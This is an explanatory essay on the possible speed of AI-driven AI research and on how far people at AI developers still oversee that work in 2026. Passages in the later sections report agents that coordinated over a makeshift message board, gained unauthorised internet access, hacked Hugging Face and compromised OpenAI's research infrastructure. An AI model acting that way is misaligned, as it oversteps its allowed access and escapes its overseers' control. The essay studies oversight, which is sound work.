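If *r* = 1.5, the exponent is one-third, so the pace of progress doubles when *A* has risen eightfold and reaches tenfold when *A* has risen 1,000-fold. If efficiency starts out growing sixfold a year, roughly the current rate from software research, the pace doubles after about ten months and reaches tenfold after about a year and a half. At that point, as much progress happens during a two-week safety review as now happens in 20 weeks.

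With *r* = 0.8, the exponent is minus one-quarter, so the pace halves once *A* has risen 16-fold, which takes a little over two years from the same start. By then the developer can run 16 times as many AI researchers as when it began, even though progress is slowing.

The starting pace matters as much as *r*. These examples start at the present rate, but Eth and Davidson expect the addition of so many AI researchers to quickly cut the doubling time to perhaps a month or two. Starting from a one-month doubling time, software with *r* = 1.5 would be improving at ten times that initial pace after about four months. With *r* = 0.7, successive doublings would take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. This counts as a fizzle, but software would still improve about 30-fold in the first year. Eth and Davidson very roughly compare that to a year of recent AI progress from software, hardware and spending together.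 The improvement would also start from AI that could already do all the work of AI research.

How much smarter the systems would be is harder to estimate. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) cites Ryan Greenblatt's estimate that a million-fold gain in software might take a developer from 30,000 AI systems at the level of top experts, thinking at 30 times human speed, to 30 million thinking at 120 times human speed. Each of the 30 million would exceed the top human expert by about three times as much as that expert exceeds a median one. Davidson and Houlden call their model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and put little faith in its specific numbers.

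### Estimates of r

Before AI takes over the work, researchers can estimate *r* by comparing past growth in software efficiency with past growth in human research effort. Eth and Davidson collected such estimates from the research group Epoch AI. The central estimates were 1.4 for image recognition, 1.1 for linear programming and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems, but only 0.8 for computer chess. Eth and Davidson then allowed for improvements that these figures leave out, such as new capabilities and better fine-tuning, and guessed that *r* for AI software as a whole was between 1 and 4.

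*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025), written for Epoch AI, gives newer estimates of *r* for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language modelling. It uses the number of papers published each year in each field as a proxy for research effort, and compares this with estimates of how quickly the field's software improved. The central estimates of *r* range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

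The uncertainty is large. For language models, the 90% interval runs from about 1.1 to 3.2, entirely above the threshold. The intervals for the other two fields, 0.7 to 2.1 and 0.4 to 2.7, extend below it, so either field could see an explosion or a fizzle.

Ho and Whitfill are sceptical of both the data and the model they used. A count of language papers misses ideas from other fields, such as the residual connections in today's language models, which drew heavily on work in computer vision. They had only an average growth rate for software quality, so they had to assume steady progress. Economists built the model for whole economies in which productivity and the number of researchers grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would multiply the number of researchers by orders of magnitude. The model also has no limit on how much work people or machines can do in parallel,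 so it implies that enough researchers could make almost unlimited progress in five minutes.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated *r* using OpenAI's staff and compute from 2022 to 2025 as the measure of research effort. Each year, staff grew about 2.3-fold, spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold, and the efficiency of training language models roughly tripled. If compute counts for two-thirds of research effort, these figures give an *r* of about 0.96, just under the threshold. Adjusting for fixed compute divides all their estimates of *r* by three, which brings them below 1. Ho and Whitfill do not consider this conclusive either, and recommend experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and seeing how much they discover.

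Chan and colleagues, who include senior researchers from several universities and staff at OpenAI and Anthropic, use the estimates of *r* based on paper counts. They calculate that if *r* stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared, the pace of AI progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half of full automation.

They calculate that figure slightly differently from the derivation above. Their equation has one exponent, λ, for how much extra researchers help and another, β, for how quickly ideas get harder to find, and *r* is the ratio λ/β. Averaging across the three fields gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, so the growth rate is proportional to A^0.39. Each doubling takes about 76% as long as the one before, and starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, nine doublings take about 17 months.

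The value of λ is suspect because it implies that doubling the number of researchers would make progress about 2.6 times as fast, whereas in practice extra researchers often duplicate one another's work. Ho and Whitfill call exponents above 1 unrealistic but hope that the ratio is more reliable than either exponent alone. If we keep the ratio and set λ to 1, the same calculation gives about 23 months instead of 17. The difference is modest compared with the uncertainty in *r*, which determines whether progress speeds up at all.

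Chan and colleagues list errors that could put the true *r* above or below the estimates. Compute grew rapidly during the years behind the data, so some of the gains attributed to software may have depended on more chips. The estimates are also based on the efficiency of training, whereas the number of AI researchers depends more directly on the efficiency of running them. On the other hand, most estimates leave out improvements made after the initial training, and they treat smarter researchers as equivalent to more researchers. If no number of mediocre researchers can replace a brilliant one, gains in ability could be worth much more than they are in the model.

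The evidence is strong enough to take an accelerating loop seriously but too weak to predict when one would happen. A developer that planned for a passage of many years would be assuming that the lower end of these ranges is right.

### Whether growth could become vertical

In the example with *r* = 1.5, the pace reaches ten times its starting value after 18 months, and *A* becomes infinite about two months later. On a graph, the curve approaches a vertical asymptote, as it does in every model of this form when *r* is above 1. Researchers expect some limit to take effect before then, but the shape still affects how short they think the passage could be, because most of the progress on such a curve comes in the last few weeks.

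In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), published by Forethought, the philosopher Toby Ord argues that this shape is harder to get in reality than in the models, because their equations let every improvement feed back immediately. In practice, when AI systems find a better training method, someone has to train a model with it before that model can contribute to the research. Ord calls the length of this cycle the generation time.

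If the generation time never falls below some minimum, only a finite number of trips can fit into any finite period. Each trip adds a finite amount, so *A* cannot become infinite in that period, however large the gains. A vertical asymptote requires generation times to shrink towards zero quickly enough that their sum is finite. If trips take two years, then one year, then six months, and keep halving, infinitely many fit into four years. But if they take one year, then a half, a third, a quarter and so on, the total time grows without limit and there is no vertical asymptote.

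For *r* = 1.5, the table compares software efficiency when improvements feed back immediately with efficiency when the AI workforce improves only once every three months, about the time it takes to train a new leading model.

| Months after full automation | A, with immediate feedback | A, with a new model every three months |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 6 | 2.9 | 2.3 |
| 12 | 15 | 6.7 |
| 18 | 890 | 29 |
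| 24 | none (infinite at month 20) | 265 |
| 30 | none | 11,700 |
| 36 | none | 23 million |

With three-month generations, a thousandfold gain takes about 27 months instead of 18, and a million-fold gain takes about three years instead of 20 months. Growth still speeds up, so the model that arrives in month 30 is about nine times as efficient as its predecessor, and the next is more than 20 times as efficient as that one. People get a natural point to stop and check every three months, but the changes between checks keep getting larger. Ord similarly argues that society would lose the chance to learn from the harm done by moderately powerful AI if each release brought a much larger jump.

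Three months may not be the minimum, because fine-tuning is faster and AI systems can rewrite the tools around a model in seconds. Ord expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements quickly because each affects only a small part of what makes a good AI researcher. He thinks that in a plausible explosion, progress would start at its human-driven rate and speed up as AI shortened the generation time. Once that time could fall no further, progress would continue at a constant but very high rate and eventually level off.

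Ord's argument also implies that people could learn only a limited amount by watching an explosion begin. A measure of capability that grew 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after would be accelerating, but not necessarily toward an asymptote. An estimate of *r* above 1 over some period is only weak evidence for an explosion, because what happens later depends on how *r* and the generation time change. Ord suggests that governments could require AI companies to report their generation times.

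The choice of measure can mislead too. The evaluator METR tracks a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take people. Ord notes that the horizon could in principle become infinite if a model did the tested kinds of task with perfect reliability. The model might still be unable to learn from a few examples or have an original idea. A system with an infinite time horizon, like one with a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3, would have reached the test's upper limit but might still be worse than a person at parts of AI research.

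Ord doesn't think any of this makes the passage safe. Even if AI only made research ten times as fast, without changing the shape of the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress at the human pace.

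## What could slow the passage enough for people to keep up?

Some researchers doubt that AI could speed up research even tenfold. They point out that AI research is experimental, and each idea has to be tested on chips that take a long time to make. Large models take months to train, and some lessons come only from events outside the company. People may have to keep doing certain tasks, and extra researchers get in one another's way. The case for a long passage is strongest when it combines these frictions, because the slowest one limits overall progress. A short passage requires overcoming all of them. If there were five, each with an independent 70% chance of being overcome, the chance of overcoming all five would be only 17%.

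The frictions are not really independent, since enough AI labour to overcome one might also overcome the others. A friction lengthens the oversight period only if it keeps slowing progress after AI has matched human researchers. One that keeps AI below human level in research only delays the start of that period.

### Chips for experiments

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats three uses of a developer's chips as possible bottlenecks: running AI researchers, testing ideas and training new models. If AI labour grew a hundredfold while the chips for experiments stayed the same, the AI researchers might design better tests and choose more carefully which ones to run. But if every idea needed the same large test, they would spend most of their time waiting for chips.

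Economists describe how easily one input can replace another with a number called the elasticity of substitution, σ. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, combine research compute *K* and labour *L* into effective research effort *F*:

F = [γK^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

If γ, the weight on compute, is one-half and *K* and *L* start at 1, a hundredfold increase in labour raises *F* about 30-fold when σ is 2. When σ is 0.5, the same increase raises *F* 1.98-fold, and no amount of labour could more than double it. Whenever σ is below 1, a fixed amount of compute limits research effort, however much labour is added. An explosion would then require ideas to get easier to find as algorithms improve. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible because it would mean that a fixed staff of human researchers could produce an explosion without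 AI.

One estimate puts σ, the elasticity of substitution between compute and labour, at 2.58, based on the choices of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff, and the companies bought so much more of it that its share of their spending rose. Companies do this when compute can replace labour.

Whitfill and Wu then counted experiments near the size of the largest models instead of raw compute, because a test for a huge model may itself have to be huge. Models grew quickly, so the price of such an experiment rose faster than wages. The companies still spent a growing share of their money on experiments, which suggests they could not do without them. This time Whitfill and Wu estimated σ at −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra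 researchers would add nothing without extra experiments.

Both answers rest on the same 27 observations, each covering one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research compute. A press report said OpenAI spent a third as much on it as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every company and year. This in effect assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, and they acknowledge that the assumption could make the lower estimate badly wrong.

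More efficient software would not remove this bottleneck by itself. Each experiment would need less computing power, but the company could also train a more powerful model with the same chips, and the experiments would have to keep up with that model. To remove the bottleneck, the company would also have to learn more from small tests. Chan and colleagues note that researchers can already extrapolate some results from very small scales, and that further research could plausibly improve the methods. If it doesn't, and experiments have to grow with frontier models, the bottleneck would lengthen the oversight period considerably. It would tighten as the number of AI researchers grew, and relieving it would take more chips.

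### Training time and slow feedback

Large training runs can take three months or more. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* (2026), the economist Phil Trammell explains that buying more chips does not fully solve this, because many of the computations in a run have to wait for the results of earlier ones. More chips let a company run more experiments at once, but it would need technological advances, such as faster chips, to shorten each one.

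Besides fine-tuning existing models, developers can make training more efficient. With a tenfold gain, they could train a model of the same capability in nine days instead of 90, or keep the run at 90 days and get a much stronger model. Nine-day runs would leave people little time between models. People would have more time if runs stayed at 90 days, but they would have a larger change to assess. Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much training time slows progress, and they say it is unclear how far the workarounds can go. Training time would lengthen the oversight period only to the extent that developers could not shorten training or chose not to.

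Data could run short too. Chan and colleagues report that, on current trends, internet data will grow too slowly after 2028 to sustain today's pace of progress, and people may struggle to write useful examples for systems better than themselves. In mathematics and coding, developers now rely more on having models attempt problems and learn from whether they succeed. Much of AI research suits this method, because an agent can change a program, run it and quickly see whether it got faster.

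Other fields give slower feedback. Suppose an AI system is learning to run companies, and a business strategy takes a year to show results. The system could try 1,000 strategies in 1,000 companies at once. It would learn a great deal at the end of the year but very little before then. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (2026) similarly argues that running physical experiments in parallel widens the search but doesn't necessarily bring the decisive test any sooner.

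Slow feedback would therefore hold back AI in biology or business more than in AI research. The full passage to superhuman ability across most cognitive work might take many years, but long before it ended, people could lose track of what AI systems were doing in AI research.

### Work that AI cannot do

AI may speed up most of a research project and leave the rest at human speed. Duraisamy (2025), in *AI, Bottlenecks and Reality*, applies a formula from computer architecture called Amdahl's law to this case. If AI makes a fraction *f* of the work *S* times as fast:

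total speed-up = 1 / (1 − f + f/S)

Suppose a project takes 100 days. AI can do 90 days of the work 100 times as fast, but people still need ten days to decide what to study and to interpret the results. The project now takes 10.9 days, about nine times as fast. Even if AI did its part instantly, the project would still take ten days, so the speed-up can't exceed tenfold while 10% of the work stays at human speed.

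People are closely involved while this lasts, and their part takes up more than nine-tenths of the project's time. But if AI then learns to do their part 100 times as fast too, the project shrinks from 10.9 days to one, and the total speed-up jumps from nine times to 100 times. Tasks that are hard to automate therefore mostly delay the start of the oversight period. By the time the last one is automated, AI may be far ahead of people at everything else, and the period could be very short.

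The tenfold ceiling assumes that every project needs the same mix of work, but in practice bottlenecks vary in strength. In *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, Benjamin Jones treats bottleneck strength as one of three main influences on how much AI speeds up a field, along with the share of tasks AI performs and how productive it is at them.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, gives the bottleneck a number. When AI takes over 90% of research tasks, the people who used to do them can move to the remaining 10%, and the company can rely less on the tasks that are scarce. Compared with people working alone, the most that research output can rise is:

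ceiling = (1 / human-only share)^(1/(1−σ))

In this formula, σ measures how easily one research task can replace another, not how easily labour can replace compute. If σ is zero, tasks cannot replace one another and the ceiling is ten, as in Amdahl's law. If σ is 0.61, the value Tadepalli uses, the ceiling is about 370, although a company would need practically unlimited AI labour to get near it.

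In Tadepalli's model, the human-only share never reaches zero, but an explosion can still happen if the share shrinks fast enough. AI also has to become more efficient, because otherwise a company whose AI could do more kinds of task would only spread the same AI labour more thinly. An explosion requires returns to research effort above 1 for each of these two kinds of progress. Tadepalli's central estimates are 3.45 for the range of tasks AI can do and only 1.07 for efficiency. Each simulation drew its inputs at random from their ranges of uncertainty, and 49% produced an explosion.

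Efficiency had the lower return in 80% of the simulations, which suggests that tasks AI cannot do are the weaker obstacle. But the model leaves out shortages of compute for experiments or training, so the 49% is probably too high if either shortage is serious.

### Limits on working in parallel

The usual growth models put no limit on how many researchers can usefully work at once. Trammell thinks this cannot be right. No number of today's engineers could double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they would have to find, make and test improvements, probably over several rounds. An accurate simulator of the production line might let them test many changes at once. Trammell calls such tools "parallelization technology". In his model, effective research effort depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the technology that lets them work in parallel.

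If that technology improves at least as fast as AI labour grows, an explosion can proceed as in the usual models. If it improves more slowly than AI labour grows but faster than the technological frontier advances, an explosion happens later. If it improves more slowly still, research may settle at a higher speed rather than keep accelerating. Trammell thinks a shortage of researchers has usually been the tighter limit, so past growth gives little guidance.

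AI researchers may be much easier to coordinate than people. New copies can start with the same knowledge, without years of education, and can share code and results. Trammell therefore thinks there could be a large one-time gain when AI takes over research. But copies of one model also share its biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have advanced quantum mechanics more slowly than one Einstein working with one Bohr, though developers should eventually be able to make AI teams more varied than human ones.

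Coordination limits matter most once AI researchers are abundant, so they would lengthen the oversight period, but they would not stop individual systems from thinking faster. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) argues that new insights come one after another and that adding agents doesn't help produce them, but that a system thinking 100 times as fast as a person could do a year of this work in a few days. Someone overseeing that system might fall months behind in a week, even with only one line of research to follow.

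Trammell says researchers have barely studied how far AI research can be split up. He suggests giving larger and larger groups of agents the same well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording when extra agents mostly duplicate work.

### Superhuman in some fields first

Chan and colleagues suggest that AI could become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it is superhuman in general, which would give society more time to respond. A company might have systems that prove theorems better than any mathematician but choose research projects badly. It would still need people who understood the work well enough to choose the projects, and this would preserve a good deal of oversight.

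It is uncertain how long such a role would last. Chan and colleagues cite evidence that, in some situations, AI systems already predict more accurately than human experts which research ideas will succeed and which next steps are worth taking.

A system can also become dangerous while it is still a poor researcher. Genewein and colleagues describe AI that found nearly a thousand flaws in the core of the Linux operating system and drafted fixes for them. Each flaw could have let someone with limited access to a computer gain greater control over it, and an attacker could use the same AI skill to find flaws to exploit. Chan and colleagues describe a July 2026 incident involving about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to be working on cybersecurity tests in isolation. The agents coordinated over a makeshift message board, gained unauthorised access to the internet and hacked into Hugging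 Face, a platform for sharing AI models. People were still doing an important part of OpenAI's research at the time.

Defences may not improve at the same rate as threats. AI could speed up the design of both viruses and vaccines, but a virus spreads by itself, whereas people have to manufacture a vaccine, distribute it and give it to each patient. Uneven progress could therefore lengthen the passage to general superhuman ability while some of the danger arrives sooner, perhaps before people agree that AI has reached human level.

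### Slow institutions and fast laboratories

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the best-known advocates of the view that AI is a "normal technology". Genewein and colleagues summarise this view as the possibility that AI's effects will be profound but no larger than those of the internet or smartphones, and gradual enough for societies to adapt without large disruptions.

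Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Narayanan take a related position in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026). They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but they argue that the pace of its effects will depend more on human and organisational change than on capability. A hospital that buys better diagnostic software, for example, still has to train its staff, change its procedures and settle who is liable for mistakes. Kapoor and his co-authors also take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, without assuming that this would lead to superintelligence.

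Slow adoption in hospitals does not slow work inside an AI laboratory, which can give a new model to its own researchers as soon as it is ready. If a hospital took ten years to adopt a system and the laboratory replaced its models every three months, the laboratory would go through 40 generations in that time. Society would then have very little time to oversee AI's development, even if it had plenty of time to adapt to the effects.

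The reply is mostly right, but a laboratory is an organisation too, and its security reviews and arguments over priorities can slow the work. Customers who adopt AI slowly also provide less money for new chips, although a software explosion could run on chips the laboratory already had.

Kapoor and his co-authors also see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended ones. This applies more directly to laboratories, because deciding what is worth studying is open-ended. If the gap lasts, this work will limit the speed-up, as the ten human days do in the Amdahl example, and keep people involved until AI can do it.

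In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad questions the claim that self-improving AI would become more intelligent at an accelerating rate until it far surpassed people. He argues that such a strong claim needs strong evidence, and that there are good reasons to expect the opposite. Ideas get harder to find, a single bottleneck can hold back a whole process, and physical limits eventually end any period of rapid growth. Improvements in inputs also tend to produce smaller improvements in performance. In chess, for instance, exponential growth in computing power brought only roughly steady gains in playing strength. If research ability works like this, a thousandfold gain in software efficiency might make AI systems only modestly smarter.

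Genewein and colleagues agree that sustained growth of this kind is a strong assumption. They expect frictions to slow growth into an S-curve well before it becomes infinite, but they say nobody knows at what point AI research would start to slow. It could be after AI had already become superhuman. Thorstad's arguments therefore count heavily against a sustained explosion. They count less against a burst that packs five years of progress into one and then fades, which could be enough to end meaningful oversight.

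### What Anthropic's and Google's data show

*When AI Builds AI*, a report by Toner, Beers and colleagues on an expert workshop, describes how some observers see the growing use of AI in AI research as a sign that full automation is coming, possibly with rapid acceleration, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools. Findings from two leading developers in the autumn of 2026 seem to support opposite views.

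METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR's staff spent 11 weeks reviewing internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. Their main measure was Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the index grew 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

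*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports estimates of the speed-up from 1.1 to 2.9, depending on how the benchmarks are analysed, and 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. Outsiders cannot fully check these judgements because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

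Progress can also speed up without AI doing more of the research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found strong evidence of acceleration since 2023 in three of four measures, and attributed it mainly to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. But METR's comparison period already includes the first reasoning models, so their arrival probably does not explain all of the later speed-up.

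Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although AI was automating some parts of the work while people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that the company's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Google DeepMind attributed its new model's above-trend score to more compute and organisational investment.

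Both findings could be correct. They describe different companies, which may use AI differently. METR's estimate also concerns models' performance on well-specified tasks, while Google assessed the whole research process. Suppose coding takes up 20% of that process and AI makes it five times as fast. By Amdahl's law, the whole process goes only 19% faster, which a company could easily miss amid the normal variation in research speed. Anthropic's models could likewise be improving quickly on tasks with clear answers and much more slowly on everything else.

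Timing may also explain part of the difference. In late November, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement a major factor in the company's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Assessments of Anthropic also changed within months. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, went further and concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had already reached its threshold for dramatic acceleration, which requires progress at twice the earlier pace. A few days later, Anthropic said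 it had met the threshold, but it based this on what it expected from future models rather than what it had observed.

METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This is evidence against frictions stopping the process early, but it is weak evidence about a tenfold speed-up. A shortage of experiments or a limit on parallel work might have little effect while people still do much of the research, but become severe once millions of AI systems doing research are competing for the same chips.

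## How much of AI research do people still oversee in 2026?

In 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind published figures on how their staff and AI systems divide the work of AI research. Most of these figures measure how much of the work AI does, not how much of it people oversee. An engineer can closely direct an AI system as it writes code, or approve the code without reading it.

### How much of the work AI does

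Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's Claude models wrote more than 80% of the lines of code that staff merged (added to the code the company runs) in May 2026. Claude's share was in the low single digits before February 2025, when Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code. Anthropic considers the 80% figure conservative because its tracking misses some of Claude's lines and because the remaining lines include some that ordinary software generated.

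The Infobae news article *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September...* (2026) reported the later figure from an Anthropic securities filing. Part of the rise may come from a different way of counting, since Anthropic's leaders had already estimated 90% or more for a broader total that included scripts and experimental code.

AI can write a large share of the code without producing an equally large gain in research. In October 2025, a post on Redwood Research's blog guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive with AI writing 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code with little value. By March 2026, with better models, the median estimate among 130 research staff at Anthropic was that AI let them produce about four times as much. Anthropic thought the true gain was somewhat lower. METR (2026), reviewing the company's February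 risk report, considered a staff survey weak evidence because of its sample size and the granularity and framing of its questions.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, from September, estimates that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. The estimate is based on ratings by Anthropic's own models, so its accuracy depends on how well a model can judge who led a piece of work. The percentage also gives little information about how closely people supervised the work. They could have read every result or checked in once a week.

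OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August, the company's research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, counting eight hours of running time as an agent-workday. Before June, agents had run for fewer hours in total than people worked. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, described the figure as more than three days of research output for each human day, but OpenAI counted running time, which can include hours spent on ideas that fail.

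OpenAI's figure covers most but not all of its agent use, and its "researchers" include managers and people who build infrastructure. Use was also very uneven. The median researcher used more than $600 of computing a day at the prices OpenAI charges customers, while the top tenth each used more than $7,000. At the average ratio, agents run for a total of nearly 25 hours during one person's eight-hour day, so someone who spent the whole day watching them would have about 19 minutes for each hour of agent work.

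Google DeepMind published a figure that measures oversight more directly. Decrypt reported in October that about 88% of the company's code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of its production code. The figure does not separate changes that needed a brief instruction from those that needed an hour of careful correction. The remaining 12% did not need a person to steer or contribute, although someone may still have reviewed them.

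### Who chooses what to work on

People still set most of the goals. OpenAI sorted its coding agents' output using an Epoch AI classification that divides AI research into deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analysing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, but high-level planning remained a very small share of their output.

This is weaker evidence than it looks, because OpenAI measured output in tokens and plans are short. A recommendation to cancel a project might take 100 tokens, while the code for that project takes a million. Agents could therefore influence many decisions even if planning remains a small share of what they write.

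Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), which covered about 400,000 sessions, found a similar division of labour among Claude Code users in general. In a typical session, people made most of the decisions about what to do, and Claude made most of those about how to do it. Claude also did more work per instruction for people who knew more about the subject. If this holds inside AI companies, the people best able to check an agent's work may be the ones who leave it alone for longest.

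Anthropic went further in an experiment it published in April 2026, in which agents worked for a combined 800 hours on an open problem in AI safety. The agents proposed the hypotheses and designed every experiment. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric, and Anthropic says setting the direction was people's only meaningful role.

People would have less reason to keep that role if AI had better research judgement. To test Claude's judgement, Anthropic used real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on open-ended problems, such as why a training run kept crashing. It picked 129 moments when the researcher had taken a detour, showed a model only the work up to that point and had it propose the next step. A separate Claude model, which could see how the session turned out, judged whether the model's step or the researcher's was better. Anthropic's best model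 from November 2025 won 51% of the time, and its best from April 2026 won 64%.

Anthropic had chosen those moments because the researcher had gone wrong, so the 64% figure does not mean that Claude usually has better judgement. In a separate set of 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

Suppose every moment in a project belonged to one of these two groups, and researchers went astray in one moment out of five. Claude's suggestion would then be better about 29% of the time (0.2 × 64% + 0.8 × 20%). It would be better more than half the time only if researchers went astray in more than two-thirds of moments. Claude could still be useful as a second opinion, but researchers usually don't realize they are on a detour until later. A researcher who always followed Claude's advice would often give up a good idea for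 a worse one.

### Who reads the work

Anthropic says that human code review has become a new bottleneck. In the second quarter of 2026, its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The securities filing that Infobae reported gives a figure of more than 45 times for the third quarter, possibly measured differently. Anthropic warns that lines of code almost certainly overstate the gain in productivity. Line counts are a better measure of the reviewers' workload, because reviewers have to read a line whether or not it is worth much.

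Suppose that in 2024 ten engineers each wrote 100 lines of code a day, with one bug in every 100 lines. They reviewed all 1,000 lines of each other's code at 200 lines an hour, which took the team five hours a day, or half an hour each. If they noticed half the bugs, they caught five a day and missed five.

If output rises eightfold and reading speed stays the same, reading all 8,000 lines would take 40 hours, or half of everyone's working day. If the team still spends only five hours, it reads an eighth of the code. That eighth contains about ten of the day's 80 bugs, of which reviewers catch five, so 75 get through, 15 times as many as before. At 45 times the 2024 output, ten people reading for eight hours each would cover only about 36% of the code.

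Anthropic has responded with an automated Claude reviewer that checks every proposed change before anyone can merge it. When the company looked back at past incidents on its claude.ai website, it found that the reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind them. If it caught a third of the bugs in the example before people read their eighth of the changes, 50 would get through each day instead of 75. The team could catch more bugs by having the reviewer pick the riskiest changes for people to read, but people would then depend on an AI system to choose what they see.

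A review bottleneck is partly a good sign, because work waits for human review only where a company still requires it. It would be more worrying if the queue disappeared without people reviewing any faster.

In April 2026, Claude shipped more than 800 fixes for a class of software errors at Anthropic. The engineer overseeing the project estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. That is about ten hours per fix. If the engineer had spent a 160-hour month checking the fixes, each would have received at most 12 minutes. The fixes reduced those errors by a factor of 1,000, so the engineer had good evidence that they worked without reading each one closely. Checking only the result is much less reassuring when a change might have side effects that nobody thought to measure.

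Interventions are more direct evidence that people follow the work as it happens. At OpenAI, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours, and agents finished the rest without any intervention. An AI classifier estimated how hard each task was and whether the agent had succeeded, and OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes. The figure doesn't show whether people were catching mistakes or just supplying missing information.

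Anthropic reports that its staff have corrected, redirected and taken over from Claude less and less often over the past year. Claude may be making fewer mistakes, or staff may be checking less carefully. Anthropic also reports that success on the most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May, up 50 percentage points in six months. But a session counts as successful if a Claude judge finds that the agent clearly did the task without needing correction, so a session with a mistake that neither the engineer nor the judge noticed would also count.

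People may also understand less of a project when they stop doing the work themselves. Several OpenAI teams used to hold office hours to help researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team stopped holding the sessions. This saves time, but it gives experienced colleagues fewer chances to hear what is going wrong elsewhere. An Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

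### Who can stop it

OpenAI stopped or restricted its own work several times in the summer of 2026. On July 20, after discovering that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, it shut down a service that runs isolated software environments for training. It later restored the service with many more restrictions. On August 7, it confined work on its Astra model to more secure environments after finding preliminary evidence that the model might have critical hacking abilities.

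In the following week, the computing allocated to reinforcement learning on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. Computing for other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall because those models already used much more. The restriction reduced work on the model that worried OpenAI but barely changed the total amount of reinforcement learning, so being able to stop one model does not mean being able to slow the research.

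By the five-part test of meaningful oversight, the developers look strongest on authority and means, because people at OpenAI shut down a central service. They were weak on knowledge and time in July, because the agents compromised the infrastructure before people found out. Knowledge may also be getting harder to obtain. Kahn reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks the company can rely less and less on reading the reasoning its models write out as they work.

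Judgement is harder to assess. People still choose research directions better than Claude does when they are on the right track, but this does not show that they can evaluate thousands of lines of code or a long chain of experiments. They are probably good at deciding which project to fund and poor at judging the details of work they have not read.

People outside the companies know even less. METR saw a private version of Anthropic's August risk report and extensive unpublished data. Anthropic redacted some of the evidence from METR's assessment of the company's research speed-up. Much of that redacted evidence could plausibly be read in several ways, and researchers at both organisations were very unsure how to combine it. Even people with unusual access may therefore struggle to tell how far the automation has gone.

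### Whether less oversight is the plan

In *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, the journalist Kelsey Piper (2026) argues that AI companies intend human oversight to shrink. The companies want AI systems to do most of the work of building better AI, and they want to run far more of these systems than people have the attention to monitor. People would read the results of AI-run experiments, review AI-written reports and try to check that the research was still on course. They would have to rely on AI to know what was happening in their own data centres.

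Piper expects the problem to worsen with each generation. A company that gives its researchers a better model speeds up their work, so the next report arrives sooner. Eventually, each report would arrive before anyone had finished reading the last one, and would describe two years of work done in two weeks. As evidence that the companies are serious, Piper cites OpenAI's statement that the share of its research compute used for internal coding agents grew 100-fold in six months.

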